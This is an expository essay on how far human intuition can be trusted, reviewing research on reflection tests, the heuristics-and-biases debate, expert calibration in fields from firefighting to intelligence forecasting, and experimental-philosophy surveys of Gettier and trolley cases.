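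Most first answers can still be wrong. Imagine 100 people, of whom 20 are right both times, 10 correct a wrong first answer, and 70 are wrong both times. Two-thirds of those who end up right were right at first, but only a fifth of all the first answers were right. The finding concerns only the people who end up right, who correct themselves less often than psychologists had supposed.

More intelligent people seem to do better mainly because their first answers are more often right. In two studies published in 2020, Matthieu Raoelison, Valerie Thompson and De Neys found a correlation of 0.42 between cognitive ability and being right from the start, but only 0.13 between ability and correcting a wrong first answer. Practice probably explains this, because people who have often done similar arithmetic no longer have to work it out. In another of Raoelison's experiments, older teenagers were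 right at first more often than younger ones, and short training can also improve adults' first answers.

Deliberation still helps even people whose first answer is right. Bago and De Neys found that such people often couldn't explain their answer properly until they had time to think, and someone who can't explain why the answer is 5 cents will have trouble convincing a friend who says 10 cents.

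But thinking for longer often doesn't help people who start with the wrong answer. Szaszi and colleagues found that 39% of those who ended up wrong had reflected on their first response. In 2023, Andrew Meyer and Frederick reported on 59 studies, most of them about the bat-and-ball problem, with 72,310 people. People often kept the wrong intuition even when the researchers got them to think more, and many kept it even after seeing simple arithmetic that contradicted it. So telling people to slow down is unlikely to be enough if they don't also know what to check.

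### The dispute over human rationality

Psychologists have drawn opposite conclusions from these experiments. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1973 that people judging uncertain matters appear to use a few heuristics instead of probability theory, and that these heuristics sometimes lead to "severe and systematic errors". Gigerenzer answered that many of these errors disappear when the problem is presented differently. He defends ecological rationality, the view that a heuristic should be judged by how well it works in the environment where people use it, rather than by whether it follows logic or probability theory.

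One of his examples is a rule called "take the best". To judge which of two cities is larger, you first consider the most reliable clue, such as whether each city is a national capital. If only one is, you choose it and ignore everything else. Otherwise you go on to the next clue. Samuels and colleagues note that in Gigerenzer's tests such simple rules were right at least as often as statistical methods that used all the information. This is good evidence that ignoring information need not reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show how often people use a rule that suits the problem.

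Samuels and colleagues argue that the two sides disagree much less than they seem to. Kahneman and Tversky's side mainly claims that people often make errors about probability and that heuristics explain many of these errors. Gigerenzer, Cosmides and Tooby mainly claim that people often judge probabilities well and that evolved abilities explain many of these successes. These claims are compatible. The conflict comes from exaggerations, such as a remark that the human mind is "not built to work by the rules of probability", or Gigerenzer's statement that "we need not necessarily worry about human rationality".

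Their best argument is that Gigerenzer himself says people reason better with counts than with percentages, and has taught doctors to use counts. If counts improve people's answers, he must agree that people given percentages often make mistakes. He also measures the improvement by the same rules of probability that Kahneman and Tversky used. Kahneman and Tversky accept that counts help and say that they discovered it.

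Gigerenzer can resist this by taking a strict "frequentist" view, on which probability applies only to repeated events, such as how many women in 1,000 have cancer. Asking for the probability that one particular woman has cancer, or that Linda is a bank teller, would then be meaningless, so no answer could break the rules. Samuels and colleagues reply that the right response would then be "Huh?", and people who give a number are still making a mistake. If people did find the question meaningless, their answers should also be scattered at random, but most are skewed in the same direction. And people often ask about single cases outside the laboratory, as when a patient wants to know whether she is ill.

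Some real disagreements remain. Gigerenzer argues that heuristics such as judging by resemblance are too vague to explain anything, and that a problem can have more than one correct answer. The Harvard question, for example, left out how often the test misses the disease. Kahneman and Tversky replied that experimenters can measure resemblance separately and test whether it predicts people's judgements, as they did with the Linda problem.

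The reconciliation that Samuels and colleagues propose also depends on the word "many". People could make many errors and many good judgements whether they were wrong 5% or 60% of the time, and that difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding how far to trust intuition. Gigerenzer's *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* states that the evidence as a whole does not support the claim that people generally fail to reason as Bayes' rule requires. This is too generous to untrained people solving written problems, since about three-quarters of them fail even when the information is given as counts. The statement could well be true of someone like the old doctor, who learns from patients as they come and finds out which of them were ill.

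## Records of expert judgement: forecasts, diagnoses and skilled work

Many real people, like the imaginary old doctor, judge similar cases for years and eventually find out whether they were right. Their records test intuition more fairly than the Linda problem does, because most of the questions come from the job rather than from an experimenter looking for errors. But experts also have instruments, colleagues and sometimes plenty of time, so it is often hard to tell how much of their success or failure is due to intuition.

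### Fire commanders, nurses and chess players

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) reports a study, begun in 1985, of how fire commanders choose what to do when they have only seconds. The researchers interviewed 26 commanders, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents, and identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. They had expected commanders to weigh up two options, but this seldom happened. In 127 cases the commander saw the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for that type. In 18 he compared options, and in the other 11 he had to invent a course of action. Commanders often didn't feel that they had made a decision, because no alternative had occurred to them.

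One fire officer led his crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the heart of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot but was strangely quiet. He did not understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The heart of the fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but the researchers think he noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not go together as they do in an ordinary house fire.

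Gary Klein's *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* mainly argues that experienced people can think of a plausible option first, without listing others. A commander, for example, then imagines carrying it out, and changes it or considers another if he foresees a problem.

These interviews are good evidence of how commanders decide, but weaker evidence that they decide well. Klein and colleagues studied how commanders made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct, and they came across some errors. Officers picked only five of the incidents partly because the outcome had disappointed them. A commander who had once ordered his crew out of a sound building might not have thought it worth mentioning. Recognition also helped much less in the one truly unfamiliar fire, which was at an oil pumping station and took a week to contain. Commanders there recognised a familiar type of situation at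 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents, and eventually called in consultants.

Kahneman and Klein describe a similar 1993 study of nurses who noticed life-threatening infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it, but interviewers drew out a list of signs by going through particular cases with them. Some of the signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses' intuitions therefore had real grounds, which other nurses could learn. But to judge how reliable the intuitions were, we would also need to know how often a nurse felt sure a baby was ill and the tests stayed negative.

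Skill is easier to measure in chess, because players' ratings depend on the results of their games. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon let players look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. A master put back about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly any better than the beginner, so his advantage came from knowing the patterns of real games. Chase and Simon estimated that masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take strong players about a decade to learn.

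This recognition seems to account for much of a player's strength. In 2004 Bruce Burns reported that performance in chess played with less than 5% of the normal time explained up to 81% of the differences in players' ordinary ratings.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. They state a probability of rain every day and soon learn whether it rained. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) conclude from several American programmes that forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities for rain and for maximum and minimum temperatures. Forecasters also consult computer predictions, so their skill isn't all intuition, but they still have to judge how sure to be.

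That skill can be narrow. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports 771 sets of forecasts made by 14 forecasters in St. Louis during the winter of 1972–73. Each set included the chance of measurable rain or snow at each of five gauges, and the chance of it at one or more of twenty gauges around the city. The forecasts for single gauges were accurate and well calibrated, but those for the whole area were much too low on average.

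The second task also requires judging how patchy the rain will be. If two gauges each have a 30% chance of rain, the chance that at least one gets wet is 30% if they always get wet together, but 51% if they are independent (1 − 0.7²). With twenty gauges the difference can be far larger. The forecasters had plenty of practice with single points, because the official forecast is for a typical point and the Weather Service generally observed rain at only one gauge. They had probably never learned how often it rained *somewhere* in the area. Some may also have misunderstood the question, although the answer sheets repeated the definitions.

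### Experts against simple rules

Psychologists have compared many other experts with formulas. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish two ways of making a prediction from a set of facts. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the facts over and forms a judgement, while in mechanical prediction a fixed procedure, such as an equation, gives the answer. A parole officer who reads a file and concludes that a prisoner will probably reoffend uses the clinical method, and a clerk who adds up points for age and past convictions uses the mechanical one.

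Paul Meehl made the comparison between expert judgement and simple formulas famous with a short book in 1954. He reviewed about 20 studies in which experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and formulas predicted things such as academic success or a return to crime. The formulas were more accurate in nearly every study, even though they used only part of the information that the experts had.

Nearly fifty years later, Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Kahneman and Klein give the count:

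| Result | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula more accurate | 63 | 46% |
| No real difference | 65 | 48% |
| Expert more accurate | 8 | 6% |

Grove and colleagues found that formulas were substantially more accurate than experts in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. Experts often did about as well as the formula, but that is still a poor result for years of training, since a formula is cheaper and quicker to use.

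Meehl thought that clinicians did badly partly because they neglected base rates, as people do in the problem about engineers and lawyers. Another reason is inconsistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he worked out a formula that imitated their judgements, then applied it to new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, even though all it did was apply the clinician's own rule consistently.

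If a clinician departs from her own rule at random, her judgements will be less accurate than the rule. Suppose the rule has a correlation of 0.40 with the true diagnosis, and her judgements have a correlation of 0.75 with the rule. Her judgements then have a correlation of only 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 with the diagnosis. If she departed from the rule because she had noticed something important that it left out, she could do better than the rule, but Goldberg's clinicians hardly ever did.

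Formulas are also better at finding weak clues, but people have to supply the information, which can include an interviewer's ratings. An expert's impression may therefore be useful as one input to a formula even if it is a poor basis for the final decision.

Meehl rightly allowed that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. But if the experts in these studies had been good at spotting such exceptions, they would probably have beaten the formulas in more than 8 of the 136 comparisons.

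The comparisons leave out most of the work that Klein admired. Building a formula requires a list of the relevant variables, a measurable outcome, many similar cases and stable conditions. Lenders have all of these, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgement. Nobody has comparable records for burning houses, so we don't know whether a formula would have got the crew out in time.

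### When does experience produce skill?

Klein and Kahneman came to agree on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain useful clues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. The clues can be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn to recognise better bets because those bets win more often in the long run.

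When either condition fails, experience can make people confident without making them skilled. People can even learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow an example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease, which is why his predictions kept coming true.

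The two conditions fit most of the records fairly well:

| Judgement | Useful clues | Prompt, clear feedback | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess master's choice of move | Yes | Yes | Very good |
| Fire commander's reading of a house fire | Yes | Usually | Impressive cases, but no measure of accuracy |
| Chance of rain at one gauge | Yes | Yes | Well calibrated |
| Chance of rain anywhere in the area | Yes | Little | Much too low |
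| Psychologist's prediction of behaviour | Weak | Often slow or missing | Seldom better than a formula |
| Political events years ahead | Very weak | Slow and unclear | No better than newspaper readers |

The last row refers to Philip Tetlock's 2005 research. Kahneman and Klein infer from his experts' failure that long-term political forecasting is impossible. That inference seems hasty and nearly circular, because it uses the experts' poor results to show that the environment is irregular, then uses the irregular environment to explain the poor results. Mandel and Barnes (2014) mention in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* that the better statistical models in Tetlock's study easily beat the best experts, so there were some regularities that the experts missed. The St. Louis experiment is a better test of the conditions, because the forecasters and the weather were the same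 for both tasks and the difference was mainly in the forecasters' practice.

A person can also meet the conditions for one part of a job and not another. In 1992 James Shanteau listed livestock judges, test pilots and accountants among the groups in which researchers had found real expertise, and stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts among those in which experienced people performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

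Doctors who run clinical trials seem to have this kind of uneven skill. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares their predictions about their own trials with what happened. On average, they gave their trials a 72% chance of finishing on time, but only 13% did. They gave a 79% chance of recruiting enough patients, but only 43% of the trials did. Their Brier scores on these two questions were 0.52 and 0.38, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. They did better at predicting whether a trial would achieve its main scientific result, with a score of 0.25 and a moderate ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. A researcher who sees a trial finish only every few years gets little practice at predicting how long one takes, and hope presumably affected their forecasts too.

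Experts may not notice the limits of their skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost useless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate. Doctors' confidence is a little more informative, but it is still a weak guide to whether they are right. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 doctors in training diagnosed 12 cases and were wrong more often than right. Their confidence ratings averaged 6.2 for correct diagnoses and 5.2 for incorrect ones.

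### A survey of national security officials

Few governments score their officials' judgements about international affairs, where much of the material is secret and people seldom state probabilities. Friedman (2025) avoided this problem in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* by running surveys at four colleges that train senior officers and officials. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 people from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 assessments. About three-quarters of the participants were serving in the military, and in most classes over 90% of the students took part.

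Each person judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were predictions, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

| Stated chance | Share of statements that were true | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32% | 0.27 |
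| 80% | 55% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.35 |
| 95% | 62% | 0.34 |

The score for the 90% answers comes from

0.57 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.43 × (0.9 − 0)² ≈ 0.35

All four scores are worse than 0.25, so the officials would have scored better by answering 50% every time. When they were completely certain, answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Over the whole survey, the average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the officials scored worse than 0.25. About 16% would have done better, on average, by choosing probabilities at random. The officials did know something, since the statements they considered more likely were true more often. But they lost the benefit of this knowledge by being too sure, and 96% would have improved their scores by making every judgement less certain.

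All nineteen groups were overconfident, and soldiers and civilians did about equally well. Members of the public who took one of the surveys online were roughly as overconfident as the officials. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, were much less overconfident. The officials' careers had apparently not taught them how confident to be in their judgements. Every group told Friedman that numerical feedback of this kind was new to them, so they had lacked one of the two conditions for learning.

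Friedman used more than 250 questions and found much the same overconfidence in nearly every subset, so a few misleading questions, like the one about potatoes, can't explain it. But the questions may have been harder than the ones officials face at work, so the overconfidence is more certain than its size, a gap of 33 percentage points between 90% and 57%.

Officials might also have struggled with percentages, which many of them rarely use. Friedman had some of them answer in words instead, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. They were even more overconfident in their predictions than in their judgements of fact, though the predictions may have been harder.

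### Believing too much

The officials were more likely to accept a false statement than to reject a true one. Their 90% answers were off by 33 points and their 10% answers by 22, though both express equal certainty. The wording of the questions could have caused this, so Friedman wrote some questions in two opposite versions. Half the officials judged the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half judged the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average answers should add up to no more than 100%. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110% on average, and the total was above 100% for 244.

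Friedman suggests that people either find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or tend to agree with whatever someone puts to them. Wason's students, too, mostly tried numbers that fitted their own rule. In 2002, American intelligence analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. An analyst who asks only how likely it is that the tubes are for enriching uranium may think of many reasons why they would be. If she has to divide 100% between uranium, rockets and other uses, a high figure for one leaves less for the others.

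Friedman also tested a form of training that took about two minutes. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read that earlier groups had been overconfident and that nearly everyone in them would have scored better with less certainty. These officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who had not read this (lower is better), an effect size of about 0.26.

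Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement. The officials hadn't learned anything about Boko Haram, and on average they still did worse than someone who always says 50%. They took the survey immediately after the reading, so the experiment can't show whether they were still more cautious a month later.

Officials put less effort into answering 40 quick survey questions than into a real decision, and Friedman treats the answers as a measure of their intuitions. He argues that first impressions still influence later analysis, and that leaders often have to act before anyone has done much analysis. Both points are reasonable, but we still don't know how many of these errors officials would make after a week's work and a review by a sceptical colleague.

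### Canadian forecasts that were too cautious

Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts that had been through just such a process. Their 1,514 forecasts came from 15 Canadian government analysts, who wrote intelligence reports on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Of all the forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. Split into the three parts that Kolassa describes, the score is

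0.016 (poor calibration) − 0.182 (telling likely events from unlikely ones) + 0.240 (unpredictability of the events) = 0.074

The small calibration error came mostly from underconfidence. To correct it, Mandel and Barnes changed a stated 75% to 90%, and a stated 90% to 100%. These and similar changes reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They tested the correction on the same forecasts they had used to find it, so it might work less well on new ones.

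Comparing the analysts' 0.074 directly with the officials' 0.280 would be unfair, because the two groups judged different things. About a fifth of the analysts' numerical forecasts were also too unclear to score, and Mandel and Barnes left these out of the main results. When they counted the unclear cases as partly right, partly wrong or unknown, the score was still only 0.090.

The analysts may have had easy questions. Mandel writes in Policy Options that "it is difficult to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time", and someone who is right 94% of the time can be overconfident by at most 6 percentage points. But the analysts were more underconfident about the harder forecasts, the reverse of the usual pattern. In a follow-up with 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* reports the same underconfidence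 and no support for the idea that easy topics explained the accuracy. A stronger test would give the same questions to people without the analysts' knowledge and measure how much worse they did.

The analysts' working conditions probably matter more. A manager reviewed each forecast, and other experts often commented on the draft, so the final figure was seldom one person's first impression. The analysts knew they might have to defend it to sceptical readers. Mandel and Barnes think this made them careful not to overstate their case, and the analysts were more underconfident about the questions that mattered most to policy. Experience also seems to have helped, because senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Shanteau had listed intelligence analysts among the poor performers, but these forecasts mostly covered a year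 or less, which gave analysts a better chance to learn than Tetlock's longer-range questions did.

Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, again found that forecasts were highly accurate but underconfident, after about a decade of Canadian research. They add that much of the accuracy disappears if readers have to decide for themselves what a word like "likely" means. Elsewhere the record is mixed. Friedman cites one study in which 199 American judgements about nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved over time, and another in which 99 American forecasts were poorly calibrated overall.

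A listener therefore needs to know who is giving a 90% estimate. From the officials in the survey, it meant a 57% chance, while from the Canadian analysts it meant near certainty. Friedman advises treating a likely outcome as nearer to 60% than 90%, but following that advice would have made the Canadian forecasts much worse. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that if agencies teach analysts only to beware of overconfidence, the analysts may become too timid to be useful.

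## Surveys of intuitions about philosophical cases

Nobody can score philosophers' judgements about knowledge as Friedman scored the officials' answers, because, as with Smith and his ten coins, no later event shows who was right. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, used this example:

Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks that she drives an American car. He has not heard that the Buick was recently stolen, or that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, another American car. Does Bob know that Jill drives an American car?

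Most philosophers say that Bob believes, but does not know, that Jill drives an American car. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, so this is a Gettier case like Smith's. Looking at Jill's car can show that Bob's belief is true, but not whether it is knowledge.

Researchers look for signs of error that they can detect without knowing the right answer. If half of all people say that a character in a story knows something and half say that he doesn't, about half of them are wrong, provided they all understood the question in the same way. If someone's answer depends on which of two stories she read first, something besides the facts of the case is influencing her. This kind of research is called experimental philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy*, its prominent methods include asking ordinary people about short stories taken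 from philosophers' thought experiments.

### Do people in different cultures agree?

Weinberg and colleagues gave the Buick story to students at Rutgers University in New Jersey and compared their answers by family background:

| Background | Bob really knows | Bob only believes | Share saying he knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 17 | 49 | 26% |
| East Asian | 13 | 10 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 14 | 9 | 61% |

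Some students might have said "knows" when they meant only that Bob felt sure. To check this, the researchers also asked about Dave, who sometimes has a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads and is right about half the time. Hardly anyone said that Dave knew. Weinberg and colleagues concluded that philosophers who appeal to "our" intuitions about knowledge may be describing only their own culture's intuitions.

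The result became famous, but the evidence for it was thin. With only 23 East Asian students, the true share who would say that Bob knows could easily be from 37% to 74%. The researchers also had no theory about students from South Asian families, and looked at their answers only after finding the East Asian difference. The philosopher Ernest Sosa argued that readers fill in whatever a story leaves out, and that people from different backgrounds may do so differently. For example, a student who assumes that Jill would only buy American cars may reasonably think that Bob knows.

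Later researchers mostly failed to find the difference. Kim and Yuan repeated the experiment in *No Cross-Cultural Differences in the Gettier Car Case Intuition* (2015) and found no difference. Stich himself helped to run two larger studies with other stories. In one story, Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home and doesn't answer her phone. Paul calls a hospital, hears that a Mary Jones has arrived there after a car crash, and rushes out to see her. The patient is a different Mary Jones, but Paul's wife has had a heart attack and is in another hospital, so he is right that she is in hospital.

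In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues analysed answers from 245 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, who read the stories in their own language. The researchers asked a plain question, whether the main character knew, and a second question, whether he actually knew or only felt he knew. On the second question, between 65% and 95% of participants denied that he knew, depending on the country and the story, and the countries did not differ reliably. On the plain question, only about a third of the Indian participants denied it. They answered in Bengali, and the researchers suspect that the usual Bengali word for knowing can also mean something closer to believing.

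For *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, Machery, Stich and colleagues tested the hospital story at 24 sites in 17 languages, with a final sample of 2,230 people. At every site but one, roughly 70% to 90% of participants denied that Paul knew when asked the second question. The exception was a group of 21 Bedouins in Israel, too small to show much. Answers to the plain question were much less uniform. Clear majorities in France, Italy, Iran and Lebanon said that Paul did know, and many other sites were almost evenly divided.

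The second question may encourage people to deny knowledge, because one of its options explains how Paul could seem to know without knowing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people in the four-country study were far more willing to grant knowledge to a man looking at a red table in good light, even on the second question. So people in many cultures see a difference between ordinary knowledge and a belief that is true by luck, although they don't always express it with the word "know".

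Some differences within countries were surprisingly large. People who correctly answered all three questions on Frederick's test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem, had two to three times the odds of denying that Paul knew, compared with people who got none right. More conscientious people were less likely to deny it. If 80% of the least conscientious people denied that he knew, the figures imply that about 60% of the most conscientious would. Nobody has a good explanation for the link with conscientiousness. Men and women gave the same answers, contrary to some earlier reports.

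Whether people ascribe knowledge in a Gettier case also depends on the story. In 2015 John Turri and colleagues reported that people ascribed knowledge just as readily as in ordinary cases when someone correctly identified a real object but could easily have been looking at a fake. The *Registered Replication Report* (2024) tested 4,724 people in 19 regions with three stories and found that they were 1.86 times more likely to ascribe knowledge in the ordinary case than in the Gettier case. *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, by Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, compared Gettier cases in which the evidence is genuine with others in which it only appears to be. People usually ascribe knowledge less often in the second kind, but some results differed between the United States and India.

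### How stable are philosophical intuitions?

Unlike the 2001 result, most findings in experimental philosophy seem to replicate. To test the field's reliability, Cova, Strickland and colleagues organised 20 teams in eight countries to repeat 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. *Estimating the reproducibility of experimental philosophy* reports that about 70% of the replications succeeded. A similar project in psychology managed only about 35%, according to Daily Nous' *Experimental Philosophy and the Replication Crisis*, which mentions large effects and cheap experiments as possible reasons for the gap. The 70% figure suggests that the surveys are fairly reliable at measuring people's intuitions, but it doesn't show that those intuitions are true.

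In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe (2021) argues that people from very different groups, and in very different situations, show much the same pattern of answers, contrary to the early picture of wildly varying intuitions. Knobe had expected the opposite and says he has "no idea" why intuitions are so stable.

In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2023) call Knobe's description of the research in an earlier paper "radically misleading". The blogger Stephen Downes quotes their count of 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report demographic differences. Knobe answers that many of these studies concern personality or thinking style, not culture, age or gender. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, he adds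 that even where groups differ, the main pattern usually appears in all of them.

The two sides are partly counting different things. Suppose that 85% of people in one country and 70% in another deny that Paul knew, while nearly everyone in both countries says that the man looking at the red table knows its colour. With enough participants, chance can't explain the 15-point gap, so Stich and Machery would count this result as a difference, while Knobe would count it as stability because people in both countries distinguish the two stories.

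Some disagreements are stronger. In a story by the philosopher Saul Kripke, the logician Gödel stole his famous theorem from a man called Schmidt. Suppose someone has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem. When she uses the name "Gödel", is she talking about Gödel or Schmidt? Several studies have found that Americans and East Asians tend to answer differently. Knobe seems to be right about Gettier cases, at least when researchers ask the second question, but he could be wrong about a case that nobody has tested across cultures.

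### What would agreement show?

If 80% of people say that Paul didn't know, the survey doesn't show whether they or the other 20% are right. Most people also give the same answer to the Linda problem, and that answer is wrong. People may also share an intuition because of a common cause that has nothing to do with truth, as Street argues about moral beliefs.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because it puts an upper limit on how reliable an intuition can be. Knobe reanalysed a large cross-cultural survey about whether people could have free will in a universe where earlier events determine everything that happens. He found that 47% of respondents said yes and 53% said no, so at most 53% were right, whichever answer is correct.

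Stable intuitions can also contradict one another. The Experimental Philosophy Blog illustrates this with a case of moral luck in which two drivers are equally drunk, but one gets home safely and the other kills a child. Many people feel that the first driver deserves fairly little blame, that the second deserves a great deal, and that a difference in luck cannot by itself change how much blame someone deserves. A person may hold all three views firmly for life, but at least one must be false.

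Agreement is stronger evidence when the question is what the word "know" means, because its meaning depends on how people use it. English speakers could hardly all be wrong about which clear cases the word covers. But Weinberg and colleagues were criticizing philosophers who use intuitions to decide how people *ought* to form their beliefs, and a whole community can agree on a bad standard for doing that.

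### Are these just ordinary judgements?

Timothy Williamson thinks we judge Bob's case using our everyday ability to tell who knows what, not a special faculty. We use the same ability when we decide whom to ask for directions. A real person could easily be in Bob's position, and it would be odd to trust our judgement of him but not of the same man in a story. On Williamson's view, distrusting such judgements in general leads towards distrusting nearly all human judgement.

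This is a good reason not to dismiss the intuition just because it concerns an imagined case. But everyday life tests only part of the ability. If I ask for directions and get wrong ones, I get lost, and I learn to be more careful about whom I credit with knowledge. If I rely on Bob's belief that Jill drives an American car, nothing goes wrong, because the belief is true. I would discover a problem only if I also relied on him for something like the make of the car. So people get little practice at recognizing beliefs that are true by luck, which is what makes a Gettier case difficult.

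### Does expertise protect philosophers?

Another defence is that surveys of the public don't matter. Physicists don't test theories by asking the public, and philosophers have spent years thinking about cases like Bob's. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) points out that this defence is fairly easy to test, because researchers can expose philosophers to the same irrelevant influences.

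Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which people read moral puzzles, including the trolley problem, affects their judgments. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch version, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. People who read Push first tend to condemn it and then judge Switch equally bad. People who read Switch first are more likely to accept it and still condemn Push. The order affected professional philosophers as much as other people.

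In a second experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave expertise every chance to help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some participants saw a third version, Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. The table gives the share who rated their two cases as morally equal:

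| Participants | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who compared Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who compared Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The ethicists' shift was larger than the other philosophers', but with 99 ethicists the difference may be due to chance. If the figures are accurate, the order of the stories decided the answer for at least three in ten ethicists. The shift was no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on the trolley problem or had already held a stable opinion about it. Half of all participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of each case. They took about twice as long, but order affected them just as much.

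Philosophers did no better than other academics on a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. When the experimenters described the outcomes as deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 32% when they described the same outcomes as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

A newcomer who reads Push first may notice a real likeness between the two cases and so have a good reason to revise her view of Switch. This is less likely to explain the effect of order on the philosophers, since 77% of them already knew the trolley problem and had presumably compared the two cases before.

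Some moral intuitions were less sensitive to order than others. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants gave Push an average of 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, both on the bad side. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which crosses the neutral point. A philosopher's argument therefore has much weaker support if it relies on the intuition that turning the boxcar is permissible than if it relies on the intuition that pushing the man is wrong.

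Many philosophers explain the difference between Switch and Push by the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect. In the first experiment, as Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, 62% of philosophers who had read Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. Even more worryingly, they seemed to be choosing a principle to fit what they had just said about the cases. The second experiment found no sign of this effect, with figures of 59% and 62%.

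Philosophers' expertise can still be defended. Both experiments concerned choices about harm and risk, so philosophers may be steadier about knowledge. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) gives some reason for doubt, since it reports that personality is related to judgements about free will even among experts on the subject. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the usual method of ethics and questions whether such experiments reveal much about expertise with thought experiments. Philosophers seldom settle a view by filling in a questionnaire; they publish arguments, which colleagues then criticise for years. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, think the defence can partly succeed if it distinguishes between the different things philosophers do. A philosopher may be very good at constructing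 a case or spotting a gap in an argument without having better first reactions than anyone else.

That would be unsurprising, because philosophers lack the clear feedback that trains a chess player's intuition. They get the approval of other philosophers instead, which can make their answers more alike without making them more accurate. Their answers may also be more alike because students who think that Bob does know choose another subject.

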